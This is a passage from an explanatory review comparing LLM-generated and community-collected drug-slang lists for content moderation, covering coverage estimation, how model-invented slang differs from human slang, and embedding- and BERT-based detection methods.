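A model may also be able to explain a term without being able to produce the exact wording behind it. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 new Chinese expressions, including disguised spellings that replace the original characters with digits or similar-sounding characters. Models often described these spellings correctly, but when asked for the original phrase, they gave a different one with the same meaning. Making a slang list is the reverse task, going from standard language to slang, but the same error would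 matter there because a keyword filter needs the exact string and can't match a term from its paraphrase.

### Estimating what is missing

Without a complete reference list, a team can still try to estimate how many terms are missing from the terms it has. One method is to query the same model repeatedly and count how often each real term appears. If almost every term has appeared many times, the model probably has no new ones left to produce, whereas a large number of terms that appeared only once suggests that further queries would produce more. In 1,000 queries, GPT-3 produced 137 of its 269 real alprazolam synonyms only once, so more queries would clearly have produced new ones.

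The reasoning can be made exact. Suppose a model produces a given term λ times per 1,000 queries on average, at random. The chance that the term doesn't appear in the first 1,000 queries but does appear in the next 1,000 is

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)) = e^(−λ) × (λ − λ²/2! + λ³/3! − …)

Multiplied out, the pieces on the right are the chances that the term appears exactly once, exactly twice, exactly three times and so on in the first 1,000 queries. Let f₁ be the number of terms that appeared once, f₂ the number that appeared twice, and so on. Adding up the chances for all terms gives

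expected new terms in the next 1,000 queries ≈ f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄ + …

If 60 terms appeared once, 25 twice, ten three times, five four times and none more than four times, the next 1,000 queries should produce about 60 − 25 + 10 − 5 = 40 new terms. Carpenter and Altman don't report how many real alprazolam terms appeared exactly twice, so the sum can't be completed for their data, but the result is probably somewhat below 137.

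The formula becomes unstable when used to predict much further ahead. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used a smoothed version to estimate how many mathematical theorems and human diseases a model could name if questioned for 100 times as long. Llama 3 70B named 1,777 diseases, and they estimated that it could name 7,564 in all. Overall, they reported that models typically output 20–50% of their knowledge, but the individual estimates for theorems and diseases ranged from 19% to 100%.

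Li and colleagues could discard invented diseases by looking up every answer in a standard catalogue. This step is essential, but it is much harder for slang. Without it, the formula would mostly predict how many more wrong terms GPT-3 could produce, since most of its one-off drug terms were wrong.

The catalogue contains 11,872 diseases, and even the estimated total for Llama 3 70B is well below that. More queries can reveal more of the terms a model learned in training, but a term that never appeared in its training data may have almost no chance of coming up, however many queries are run. The estimated total therefore doesn't measure the size of the community's vocabulary.

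The other method compares two lists. Ecologists use it to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. If one list has n₁ real terms, another has n₂, and m terms are on both, then the total number of terms in use is roughly

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a model names 60 real terms, a community list has 50, and 30 are on both. The model has named 60% of the community list. If that list is a fair sample of all the community's terms, the model's 60 terms are also about 60% of the total, so the total is about 100. The two lists together contain 80 terms, which leaves about 20 missing from both.

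This works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a term more likely to appear on the other. Suppose the community has 300 terms, but public websites explain only 100 of them, and both the model and the people who compiled the list learned their terms from those websites. The overlap could still be 30, and the formula would still give a total of 100. The model would appear to cover 60% of the terms when it actually covered 20%, and 220 terms would be missing from both lists, not the estimated 20.

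Repeated queries have the same weakness. Once a model has named nearly every term on those websites, few terms appear only once in its answers, so the estimated number of missing terms approaches zero even though the other 200 are still missing. Using both methods wouldn't help, because both overlook terms that aren't on those websites and would therefore agree on a wrong estimate.

GPT-3's drug terms and RedMed are an especially poor pair for the overlap method. RedMed came from Reddit comments, which GPT-3 may also have learned from, and each prompt contained three RedMed terms. These seed terms could raise the overlap by steering the model towards similar terms, or lower it because a model continuing a numbered list may be less likely to repeat items already on it. Counting spelling variants as different terms also lowers the overlap, which raises the estimated total.

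A better comparison would use terms that experts found in a random sample of the community's posts but have not published. Even then, the sample could miss terms that appear in very few posts.

### Newer models

The GPT-3 figures are old, and nobody appears to have repeated the naming test with a model from 2025 or 2026. More recent studies have mostly asked models to explain terms or judge them in context. On the Chinese expressions, the best model that Zhao and colleagues tested, Kimi-K2.5, defined 67.74% correctly, and GPT-5.1 defined 50.89%, both without extended reasoning. Those results are for a different language and task, so they can't be used as an updated coverage figure.

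Rerunning the old test on newer models would not answer the question either. The dogwhistle glossary has been public since 2023, and Sasse and colleagues warn that it may be in those models' training data. A high score could reflect knowledge of how people talk online or just memorization of the glossary.

Newer models probably name more of the terms that outsiders have documented, and one with web search could look up the glossary. It's harder to guess how they would do on terms that outsiders haven't documented. De Kock and colleagues point out that developers often remove toxic text from training data, which makes a model less likely to produce such text but may also leave it with less information about hateful slang.

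## How does slang written by a model differ from slang people use?

A chatbot asked for slang can give terms from its training text, terms it makes up, or both. The coverage figures for GPT-3 concern terms that already existed. Wu and Sun mainly studied invention, comparing 58,197 slang usages written by two models with 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary, a website that records slang people use. The results show what sort of words a model produces when it makes them up, but not how accurate a list of drug terms will be.

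### How the comparison worked

Each usage consists of a term, a definition and an example sentence. One dictionary entry defines "bruddah" as an alternate spelling of "brother", with the example "Safe, my bruddah". The models were GPT-4o and the smallest version of Llama 3, both from 2024 and well behind today's best.

Wu and Sun gave the model a definition from the dictionary in some prompts and asked for a term to fit it, and in others they let it choose the meaning. They also varied the kind of term, asking for a newly coined word, an existing word with a new meaning, or either. A program looked up each term in Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, and discarded any that broke the instructions.

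When a model chose its own meanings, it often repeated itself. At ordinary settings, 1,000 attempts produced only 353 different pairs of term and meaning. Adding a random number to each prompt raised this only to 364. Wu and Sun got 765 usable entries from 1,000 attempts after raising the temperature to 1.2 and excluding the least likely tokens.

The wording of the prompts is a weakness of the study. The prompts described the model as a "creative slang dictionary generator" and asked for "novel" slang, whereas the dictionary contains slang that had already caught on. Some of the differences may therefore be between new and established slang rather than between machines and people. A fairer comparison would give the same prompt to human volunteers, who might also invent some silly words.

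Not all of the models' slang was new. The published samples of GPT-4o's output include "doomscroll" and "sloshed", both with their usual meanings. Wu and Sun don't report how much of the output was already in use.

### Coined words and reused words

When the prompt allowed both new words and reused ones, both models mostly coined new words, while the dictionary had a more even mix. Supplying real definitions made GPT-4o reuse existing words more often, though still less often than people do. Wu and Sun show the proportions in a chart. The only count in their text contradicts the sentences around it, even in the published version, and is probably a mistake.

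The paper's random samples fit the main claim. All five terms that GPT-4o wrote when it could choose the meaning and type look like coinages, such as "jugglework" for balancing many tasks at work. When it had to match a given definition, four of its five terms were existing words or phrases. Ten samples are far too few to estimate a proportion.

The dictionary's balance between coined and reused words may also be partly due to how the terms were sorted. Wiktionary lists plenty of slang, so a word coined decades ago could count as an existing word. If that happened often, the study overestimates how much people reuse words.

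Wu and Sun also measured the terms themselves. The table gives averages, with standard deviations (which measure how widely the scores vary) in brackets.

| Measure | Dictionary | GPT-4o, meaning supplied | GPT-4o, free choice of meaning | Llama 3, free choice of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts per coined word | 2.03 (0.84) | 2.44 (0.80) | 2.63 (0.66) | 1.70 (0.74) |
| Distance between a compound's meaning and its parts' meanings | 1.286 (0.058) | 1.277 (0.055) | 1.250 (0.058) | 1.290 (0.061) |
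| Novelty of reused words | 1.141 (0.209) | 1.231 (0.127) | 1.226 (0.107) | 1.222 (0.124) |

The slang words GPT-4o coined had more parts than those people coined, and Llama 3's had fewer, so the two models don't coin slang in the same way. A program split the words into parts, and its counts are hard to interpret for nonsense words. It split "sploodlekabob", GPT-4o's word for a delightful combination of foods, into five parts, most of which mean nothing.

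The other two measures use embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. For a compound, a smaller distance between the parts and the whole means that the parts give a better hint of the meaning. Code words are meant to be hard to work out, but GPT-4o's compounds were slightly easier to work out than people's when the model could choose the meaning.

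For a reused word, novelty is the distance between its slang meaning and the average of its ordinary meanings:

novelty = ‖E(slang meaning) − average of E(each ordinary meaning)‖

People's slang ranges from small extensions of a word's meaning to very remote ones, while the models' reuses of existing words cluster at the more remote end. On an embedding-based score, where higher means more remote, "couch potato", for someone who sits watching television, scored 0.64, and "meatloaf", for a substantial but uninspired project, scored 1.41.

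Part of this difference may come from the age of the human slang. A word's novelty score falls once a dictionary lists its slang meaning alongside its ordinary ones. Wu and Sun found that human slang whose meaning Wiktionary didn't list had an average novelty of 1.180, with a standard deviation of 0.162. Using these figures shrinks the gap between people and GPT-4o, when the model was free to choose the meaning, by nearly half in both the average and the standard deviation. The models and people barely differed in how hard a reused word was to predict from the rest of its sentence.

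### What this means for drug slang

Aloraini, Batista-Navarro and colleagues point out in *The SlangTrack Dataset* that words like "pot", which have both slang and ordinary senses, are difficult for language software. A coined word such as "jugglework" would be much easier to filter.

A model that invents drug terms will probably produce too many that are easy for a classifier to detect and too few of the harder kind, which are ordinary words with a second, drug-related meaning. Nobody seems to have counted what share of drug slang consists of ordinary words, but there are enough well-known examples for the shortage to matter.

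In a keyword filter, though, the bias towards coinages has one advantage. A made-up word that nobody uses only takes up space on the list, whereas a made-up drug meaning for an ordinary word like "umbrella" would make the filter flag people talking about the weather.

These findings apply only to the slang in a list that a model invents. A team that asks what dealers call fentanyl wants terms already in use, and a model may be much better at recognising or recalling those than one would expect from the slang it invents. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Informal Language Processing*, found that GPT-4 was good at detecting slang in film subtitles without being shown examples. In the drug study, GPT-3's most frequent answers were brand names and spelling variants rather than whimsical coinages.

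A model may invent slang when a prompt asks for more terms than it has learned. If asked for exactly 50 street names for an obscure drug, for example, it can complete the list only by making some up. The list won't show which terms are real. It is safer to let the model return a short list, or none.

### Cheerful subjects

Wu and Sun also compared what the slang was about. They took 1,000 definitions from the dictionary and 1,000 from each model, using output where the models could freely choose the meaning and type. A program then grouped words that tended to occur together. The dictionary's groups included words about sex, money and women, along with several swear words. GPT-4o's groups had many words like "excitement", "laughter", "energy" and "surprise". Llama 3's definitions mentioned parties, dancing and concerts, and repeatedly used two words the model had made up, "flumplen" and "snurfle".

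The dictionary isn't a fair sample of everyday speech, since people who record slang may be more inclined to include rude words. Its word groups also contain fragments of deletion notices. But the dictionary would have to be heavily skewed toward rude words to account for the whole difference.

This bias matters less to a team that names a specific drug, because the request already supplies the meaning. When Wu and Sun supplied sexual definitions, GPT-4o wrote terms for them. An open-ended request is riskier. A team that asks for "slang teenagers use online" could get a long list with no terms for drugs or sex, and might conclude that few such terms exist.

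### Does safety training explain the difference?

Wu and Sun suggest that the cheerfulness may come from alignment training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer. This training could steer the model away from offensive subjects and towards neutral or positive ones. The idea is plausible, but they don't test it. Both of their models had already been through such training, whereas a proper test would compare the same model before and after it.

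The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from swearing. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) compared 11,000 human tweets on controversial topics with tweets by two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3 models. Each model wrote its own casual version of a real tweet from a short description of the tweet's topic and stance. The ordinary chat versions of the models hardly ever swore. After a little further training (fine-tuning) on up to 2,000 unrelated tweets from 2019, the models swore at almost the same rate as people, around 3.5%.

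The tweets used to fine-tune the GPT models had passed OpenAI's moderation filters, so they were presumably fairly mild. A model is unlikely to have learned to swear from so little text. More likely, it already had the vocabulary, but earlier training had made those words rare in its output. Crude slang could be missing from a generated list for the same reason, with no refusal to alert the user.

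Dawkins and colleagues expected all the models to use less internet slang, such as "lol", than people do. The GPT-4o models did, but the Llama models used more. The Llama models also favored different abbreviations. The larger one wrote "ppl" and "omg" far more often than people did, while people wrote more "lol" and "u". Both families had been trained to mostly avoid profanity, so that training can't fully explain the difference in slang. Fine-tuning reduced the mismatch in word choice here too.

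Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) come closer to a before-and-after comparison in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine models write replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones. Replies from models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) were harder to tell from human replies. That fits the hypothesis, although instruction tuning changes much more than a model's willingness to offend.

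Instruction tuning explains other results from the same study less well. For nearly all the models, including ones without instruction tuning, toxicity was one of the best clues to whether a model or a person had written a reply. Two of the untuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus, were also among the furthest from people in the subjects and emotions they wrote about. Something besides instruction tuning must be contributing, perhaps the choice of training text or the way a model picks its words.

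In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) used models altered so that they would not refuse to write toxic text, and had them rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones. The human-written dataset contained 390 different insults, and the ten machine-written ones contained between 293 and 386. The bigger difference was in how often each word appeared. One model used its most common swear word over 15,000 times, nearly five times as often as its second most common. In the human data, the most common word appeared less than twice as often as the next. Refusals alone clearly don't explain the narrow vocabulary, although removing them doesn't undo everything that safety training did.

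The narrow vocabulary of machine-written insults also appears in other machine-written text. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that as the amount of text increased, the number of different words grew more slowly in machine-written text than in human text, whichever model wrote it. Generating more examples is therefore a poor way to fill in missing words.

Preference training can also change a model's vocabulary for reasons unrelated to safety. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied why models overuse words like "delve". They imitated the rating process with human participants, who consistently preferred versions of a text that contained certain words. Raters may likewise prefer cheerful slang to crude slang, even without instructions to penalise offensive answers. The word "creative" in Wu and Sun's prompts may also have encouraged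 a cheerful tone.

Safety training probably makes models swear less, and it may remove some crude terms from their lists. There is weaker evidence that it leads them to choose cheerful subjects, and little reason to think it causes their bias towards newly coined words. None of these studies measured its effect on drug terms.

Newer models don't necessarily write more like people. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared four ChatGPT models with 240 people on general writing, not slang. The two newest models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most from the human writers. GPT-4.5 had a more diverse vocabulary than the older models, so a model can become more varied and less human-like at the same time.

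### Can a model learn from generated slang?

Finally, Wu and Sun tested whether generated slang is as useful as real slang for teaching a smaller model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on sets of 1,000 examples from either the dictionary or GPT-4o, setting aside a fifth of each set for validation. The model then had to choose the slang term missing from a sentence and the right definition of a term, each from four options, and write a definition. They scored the written definitions by how close their embeddings were to those of the correct ones. Each test used 500 entries from the dictionary and 500 from a collection of slang in film subtitles.

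| Examples used for fine-tuning | Test entries | Choose the term | Choose the definition | Write a definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dictionary | 89.1% | 91.0% | 0.471 |
| GPT-4o, free choice of meaning | Dictionary | 88.9% | 91.4% | 0.486 |
| GPT-4o, meaning supplied | Dictionary | 88.6% | 91.3% | 0.494 |
| Dictionary | Dictionary | 88.2% | 91.4% | 0.500 |
| None | Subtitles | 92.8% | 84.4% | 0.464 |
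| GPT-4o, free choice of meaning | Subtitles | 92.2% | 85.2% | 0.475 |
| GPT-4o, meaning supplied | Subtitles | 92.4% | 83.8% | 0.481 |
| Dictionary | Subtitles | 92.6% | 82.8% | 0.487 |

Neither source helped much on the multiple-choice questions. The largest change, a drop of 1.6 percentage points (eight of 500 questions), came from training on real slang. These tests may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since the wrong options were random entries, often unrelated to the sentence.

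Fine-tuning on real examples improved the model's written definitions more than fine-tuning on GPT-4o's examples. GPT-4o's examples gave about three quarters of that improvement when the meanings came from the dictionary, but only about half when GPT-4o also chose the meanings. Wu and Sun think the fine-tuning mainly taught the model to write in the style of a dictionary, so the advantage of real examples may have little to do with understanding slang.

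Fine-tuning also passed on GPT-4o's tendencies to Llama 3. Llama 3's coinages averaged 1.70 parts at first and 2.04 after fine-tuning on coinages whose meanings GPT-4o had chosen. Fine-tuning on human coinages raised the average only to 1.81. Wu and Sun warn that a smaller model can pick up many of a larger one's biases this way, which is a problem for anyone who wants it to reflect how people talk. Supplying the larger model with the meanings of real slang reduces the problem somewhat, but a team then needs a source of real slang.

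## How are terms gathered from real communities, and what do those lists miss?

A community list collects slang terms from text written by the people who use them. Software can find the terms by searching for words used like known drug names, or people can read posts and note down the terms they see. With both methods, each term comes from a post that shows someone used it.

### Looking for words in similar company

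Words with similar meanings tend to turn up in similar sentences. Word2vec, a program from 2013, makes use of this by giving every word an embedding, the kind of list of numbers that Wu and Sun used to compare meanings. In the version most relevant here, the program works through a large body of text, tries to guess each word from the few words on either side, and adjusts the numbers after each guess. Words that fit the same gaps end up with similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they have nothing in common:

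cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Researchers can find slang for a drug by taking a known term for it and ranking other words by their similarity to that term. Simpson, Adams and colleagues did this for marijuana in *Detecting Novel and Emerging Drug Terms Using Natural Language Processing* (2018). They trained word2vec on 82.6 million US tweets from July 2016, which contained about 884 million words and symbols. They kept emojis and joined common two-word phrases into single units so that both could appear as candidates. They got 200 candidates by starting with one well-known slang term and requiring a similarity of at least 0.46.

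Only 65 of the 200 terms were names for marijuana, a precision of 32.5%. Another 50 referred to smoking equipment or ways of using the drug, 57 concerned other drugs, and 28 had no clear connection to drugs. Like GPT-3, word2vec returned terms for other drugs, probably because people write about different drugs in much the same way.

To see what the method missed, Simpson and colleagues asked drug researchers in Denver, Chicago and Philadelphia which marijuana terms were current in their cities. The tweets contained 32 of the experts' terms, and the method had found 15 of those (47%). It had also found 30 terms that the experts hadn't listed. Some were old words that any expert would know, so not all of them were new, but several seemed to have entered use only a month or two before the tweets. One was a pair of leaf emojis, which the researchers had not seen on any official list.

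They then read up to 200 tweets for each of the 32 expert terms to see how often it meant marijuana. The method had found every term that meant marijuana in at least 21.8% of its tweets, including "pot" at 33%, and had missed every term at 21.3% or below.

The explanation is that word2vec gives a word only one embedding, which blends all its uses. As a simplified model, suppose the embedding is a weighted average of a drug sense and an unrelated everyday sense, and the drug sense accounts for a share p of the uses. Its similarity to a pure drug word is then

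p / √(p² + (1 − p)²)

This is 0.99 when p is 90%, 0.71 when it is 50% and 0.24 when it is 20%. Real similarities also fall as the everyday sense becomes more common, but less regularly. Terms that meant marijuana about 1% of the time still scored between 0.25 and 0.40.

The 22% boundary shouldn't be taken as a general rule. Simpson and colleagues chose the cutoff of 0.46 because it worked best against the same expert list. The most similar of the missed terms scored 0.45. A lower cutoff would have caught more ambiguous words along with more wrong ones.

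### How much does the extra vocabulary add?

RedMed, the Reddit lexicon that supplied GPT-3's seed terms, was also built using embeddings. Its makers looked for words whose embeddings were close to that of each drug's name. According to Carpenter and Altman, RedMed's makers then checked whether each candidate resembled the name in spelling or sound, matched the marking on a pill, or led to the drug in a Google search.

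The lexicon, published in 2019, covers 2,978 drugs. Its makers found that 79% of drug mentions were exact names, 14% were misspellings and 6.4% were synonyms. Searching only for exact names would have missed about 20% of the mentions, mostly because of misspellings. But these percentages cover only the mentions that RedMed could recognise, so they leave out any slang missing from the lexicon. And because the lexicon covers so many drugs, many of the mentions must be of ordinary medicines, for which people have less need of slang.

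Slang can matter far more for an illegal drug. In *Patterns of Routes of Administration and Drug Tampering for Nonmedical Opioid Consumption* (2021), Balsamo, Bajardi and colleagues used word2vec to find candidate terms in 32 Reddit forums where people discuss taking opioids. A toxicologist and the team accepted 128 of the 297 candidates. With these added to the starting vocabulary, the team found 62% more mentions of heroin, 14% more of oxycodone, 4% more of fentanyl and 1% more of methadone.

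Those differences partly reflect the starting vocabulary, which already contained plenty of slang for oxycodone and very little for heroin. Some of the new heroin terms also have everyday meanings, and the 62% includes every appearance of them. In a forum about opioids, most of those appearances probably refer to heroin, but the same words would retrieve many irrelevant posts elsewhere.

Smith, Lavertu and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the opioid epidemic via social media discussions*, avoided this problem by manually removing ambiguous terms from RedMed's opioid vocabulary. They still found 6.3 million opioid mentions in Reddit comments from 2006 to 2022. Removing ambiguous terms is sensible for following trends, where a steady undercount does little harm, but a moderation team that did the same would miss euphemisms.

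### Hiding the drug's name

Zhu and colleagues wanted to find those euphemisms, so they looked for sentences that call for a drug name and asked what else could go there. They used BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, and gave it further training on the posts they were searching. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect every sentence that contains a formal drug name, and hide the name.
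2. Have BERT guess the hidden word, and keep the sentence only if a drug name is among its top five guesses. "She went to rehab for ___" would probably pass. "I can't find any ___" would probably fail, because almost anything could be hard to find.
3. For each remaining sentence, have BERT give every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. Add up each word's probabilities and rank the words by their totals.

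In symbols, the score of a word c is

w(c) = Σ P(c fills the blank in m), summed over the kept sentences m

A word like "pot" can score highly even if most people use it for cooking, because the sentences about cooking never enter the sum.

The table shows the share of the top-ranked terms that appeared in the researchers' answer keys. The weapon and sexuality columns show results for the full method.

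| Terms counted | Drugs, full method | Drugs, without step 2 | Drugs, word2vec | Weapons | Sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Top 20 | 45% | 30% | 10% | 45% | 40% |
| Top 50 | 46% | 26% | 8% | 32% | 28% |
| Top 100 | 36% | 26% | 9% | 20% | 19% |

The true figures are somewhat higher. Zhu and colleagues looked at ten of the drug terms marked wrong and judged only five to be real errors, although they seem to have been lenient about "alcohol" and "cigarettes".

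A second program matched euphemisms to the drugs they stood for. It hid the euphemism in each sentence, predicted which of 33 drugs belonged there, and took the most common prediction. Its first choice was right for 20% of the drug euphemisms, compared with about 3% by chance. The right drug was among its top three choices for 38%, so moderators would still have to work out most of the meanings themselves.

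Song, Jang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* that the method also cannot propose words outside BERT's fixed vocabulary, which lacks some common drug names. BERT splits "meth" into "met" and "h", which is probably why "met" appeared among the supposed drug terms.

Zhu and colleagues' method didn't transfer well to hate speech either. In early trials on racial slurs, it produced many false matches. They suspect this is because a drug euphemism usually has one specific meaning, whereas people in their data used slurs loosely and interchangeably with ordinary swear words. They don't know whether the problem can be solved.

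### Learning from context alone

Song and colleagues think ambiguous words like "speed" (amphetamine or quickness) need a method other than a list. Their program, JEDIS, judges whether a particular noun in a sentence refers to a drug.

Such a program needs labelled examples, which take a lot of work to produce by hand. Song and colleagues instead had software label forum posts using 46 unambiguous drug names from the DEA list, an approach called distant supervision. Each appearance of these names became an example of a drug word. Up to five other nouns from the same sentence became examples of ordinary words, as did random nouns from sentences without these names. Some of these labels are wrong. If a sentence names heroin but uses slang for cocaine, the slang term can be labelled as an ordinary word.

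A program trained on these examples could do well just by memorising the 46 names. To prevent this, the main part of JEDIS sees the sentence with the noun hidden and has to judge from the surrounding words. A second part does see the noun, through an embedding that changes with the sentence. It helps when the context is vague: both "ketamine" and "Fridays" fit after "I love". The final probability combines the two,

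p = α × p(context) + (1 − α) × p(word)

where α is between 0.9 and 0.99, so the context counts for at least nine tenths.

For the test, two specialists from a cybersecurity company labelled 1,000 sentences from Reddit and 1,000 from the forum of Silk Road, a dark-web drug market that the FBI shut down in 2013. They marked 447 drug words among 4,559 nouns in the Reddit sentences and 473 among 5,531 in the Silk Road ones. No sentence contained any of the 46 names, so the test measured only how well each method recognised other words.

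| Method | Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 | Different terms found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec list | Reddit | 89.1% | 23.7% | 37.5% | 32 of 178 |
| Zhu and colleagues' list | Reddit | 59.0% | 25.7% | 35.8% | 17 of 178 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reddit | 43.1% | 79.2% | 55.8% | 129 of 178 |
| JEDIS | Reddit | 66.6% | 62.0% | 64.2% | 101 of 178 |
| Word2vec list | Silk Road | 79.1% | 32.8% | 46.3% | 39 of 169 |
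| Zhu and colleagues' list | Silk Road | 50.3% | 41.2% | 45.3% | 27 of 169 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Silk Road | 39.2% | 79.1% | 52.4% | 137 of 169 |
| JEDIS | Silk Road | 58.1% | 69.3% | 63.2% | 113 of 169 |

JEDIS had the best F1 score on both sets and found three times as many different terms as the word2vec list. But a third of the words it flagged on Reddit and two fifths of those it flagged on Silk Road were wrong. Many of these mistakes involved legal drugs such as caffeine, which people discuss much as they discuss illegal ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, found the most drug words but also raised the most false alarms.

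The test puts lists at a disadvantage because it leaves out the formal names that any list would catch. Song and colleagues also seem to have tuned JEDIS and several competing methods on the test sentences, so the scores may all be a little high.

Keeping only the clear sentences had made Zhu and colleagues' list much more accurate. But when Song and colleagues trained JEDIS only on clear sentences in another experiment, precision rose to 79.5% while recall fell to 27.7%. The smaller amount of data didn't cause the drop, because a training set of the same size that included vague sentences gave a recall of 62.2%. A few clear sentences may be enough to show that a word is slang, but a program that has to catch each use of it must also handle the vague ones.

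JEDIS still needs known terms to learn from. When it had only 23 of the 46 names, its recall on Reddit fell from 62.0% to 34.5%. Adding 18 terms that it had correctly found raised its F1 score by less than one point. A team can therefore start with a short list and use JEDIS to extend it, as long as someone checks each addition.

JEDIS can also produce a list by checking every noun in a set of posts. Song and colleagues ranked words by the number of times JEDIS flagged them, multiplied by the square of the share of uses it flagged. A word flagged in all of its 100 uses scores 100, while one flagged in 200 of its 400 uses scores 50. The ranking favours words that nearly always mean a drug, so an ambiguous word needs many more drug uses to rank as high.

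### Building a list by reading

People can also build a list without this software. Thaikla, Oo and colleagues (2026), in *Illicit drug marketing on social media in Thailand*, studied posts advertising drugs during 2025. They began with terms from their earlier monitoring work, published research and a first look at public posts. The list covered drug names, slang, altered spellings and emojis, along with phrases about delivery, limited stock and how to contact the seller. They added new words or symbols found during screening only after the team had reviewed them and confirmed that they were relevant to drug marketing.

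The researchers searched every day for a year, using an account with no history so that past activity would not influence the results. They also followed posts and accounts that the platforms recommended from those searches. Following recommendations can reveal unfamiliar slang, because a recommended post may contain none of the terms already on the list.

The final collection had 6,446 posts. Slang or other substitute wording appeared in 74.2% of them and emojis in 28.6%. These percentages describe only the posts the team found, mostly with a list that already included slang and emojis. The team was less likely to find posts that relied on unknown code words or used none of the listed vocabulary. Thaikla and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some terms as the language changed.

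A human reader can learn a term from a single post, even if it is an ordinary word used in an unusual place. Software needs many examples, but it can go through millions of posts. The two approaches work well together. Simpson's and Balsamo's teams both used software to propose candidate terms and people to check them.

### Where community lists fall short

A slang list depends on where it was collected. JEDIS's F1 score fell by five to eight points when Song and colleagues trained it on one of their two forums and tested it on the other, although drugs were a common topic on both. *The Use of Natural Language Processing Methods in Reddit*, a review of opioid research, reports that Adams and colleagues found Reddit a better source of opioid synonyms than Twitter. But according to Smith and colleagues, only 11% of American adults say they use Reddit, and those users tend to be young and male.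 Simpson and colleagues used only tweets with location data, which excludes everyone who keeps that setting off. In the Thai study, 84.7% of the posts came from X.

Much of the relevant conversation is also private. Of the Thai posts, 41.8% directed buyers to another channel, such as a messaging account, which the researchers did not examine. Smith and colleagues note that Reddit users have discussed moving drug conversations to private chats, and that more might do so if they knew researchers were watching.

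Rare terms are a problem for all the automatic methods. Simpson and colleagues' model excluded anything that appeared fewer than ten times in the month's tweets. Balsamo and colleagues dropped words that appeared fewer than 100 times in a year. A new term used by a few dozen people could easily fall below either limit. In trial runs, Simpson and colleagues also found that Twitter users didn't discuss heroin or methamphetamine often enough for their method to work at all.

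Researchers can also lose access to their source. Pushshift, which had made Reddit's archive easy to download, became unavailable to them in about late 2023. Smith and colleagues describe Reddit's own service as more limited, though copies of the archive were still circulating in September 2024. *Insights About Nitazene Use From Self-reported Experiences on Reddit* describes how the US National Drug Early Warning System still tracks drug keywords across about 80 Reddit communities. The system detected a rise in mentions of nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids, between 2023 and 2024.

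The people who wrote these posts rarely agreed to take part in research. Zhu and colleagues' university does not treat the analysis of public posts as research on human subjects, provided that the researchers don't contact anyone, collect identifying details or combine sources to uncover private information. This rule determines whether the study needs an ethics review, but a person who posts about addiction on a public forum may still not expect to end up in a dataset. In Balsamo and colleagues' Reddit data, people who had since deleted their usernames wrote 25% of the original posts and 7% of the comments. Researchers can reduce the risk by removing names, links and phone numbers and paraphrasing examples, as Thaikla and colleagues did, or by limiting access, as Song and colleagues do by sharing their labelled sentences only with researchers who identify themselves and explain their purpose.

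Checking the terms takes skilled people, and they don't always agree. Two of Simpson's team independently sorted the 200 candidate marijuana terms and disagreed about 44, which a third person settled. The work also has to be repeated, because a list starts to go out of date as soon as collection stops. Song and colleagues published in 2025, but their Reddit posts end in 2017 and their Silk Road posts in 2013. Outside the drug trade, *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), which collects coded complaints from Chinese online reviews, also lacks expressions that appeared after its cutoff date, and probably many rare ones from before it.

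The table compares community lists with generated lists and with official ones such as the DEA's.

| | Generated list | Official list | Community list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Limited by the model's training data, unless it can search the web | Depends on when the agency publishes a new edition | Can include terms only weeks old, but needs fresh posts to stay current |
| Rare terms | Repeated queries find some, along with many wrong ones | Includes some very local terms that police or informants reported | Software misses terms with too few examples; a reader may catch them |
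| Ambiguous words | May include them, with no measure of how often they refer to drugs | Includes many, also without that measure | Word2vec misses those that seldom refer to drugs; methods that use context find more |
| Emojis | GPT-3 named none of those in the dogwhistle glossary; newer models may do better | The DEA issued a separate sheet in 2021 | Included if the researchers keep them in the data |
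| Evidence of real use | None until someone checks | Reports from police, analysts and informants | The posts themselves, though someone must confirm the meaning |
| Cost | Very low to produce, more to check | Free to the user | High: access to posts, computing or reading time, and expert review |
| Privacy | The team needn't collect anyone's posts | The team needn't collect anyone's posts | The team handles sensitive posts, usually without the writers' consent |

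## What happens when generated terms train or test a classifier?

The most informative experiment would be to train one classifier on a generated list and another on a community list, then compare them on real posts. Nobody appears to have published one. *Impromptu Cybercrime Euphemism Detection* comes closest. It used ChatGPT's list of drug euphemisms to supply the terms for a development set. This role was small but influential, because developers use the labelled examples in a development set to choose settings or decide when to stop training.

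### A development set from ChatGPT

The researchers wanted to detect euphemisms that people make up on the spot. These are rare and don't appear on any list, so a program has to recognise them from context. Their program, CAMIT, first discards most of the sentences that have nothing to do with drugs. In the rest, it hides a word or phrase and predicts what belongs there, much as Zhu and colleagues' method did. If drug names rank high among the predictions, the hidden term may be a euphemism.

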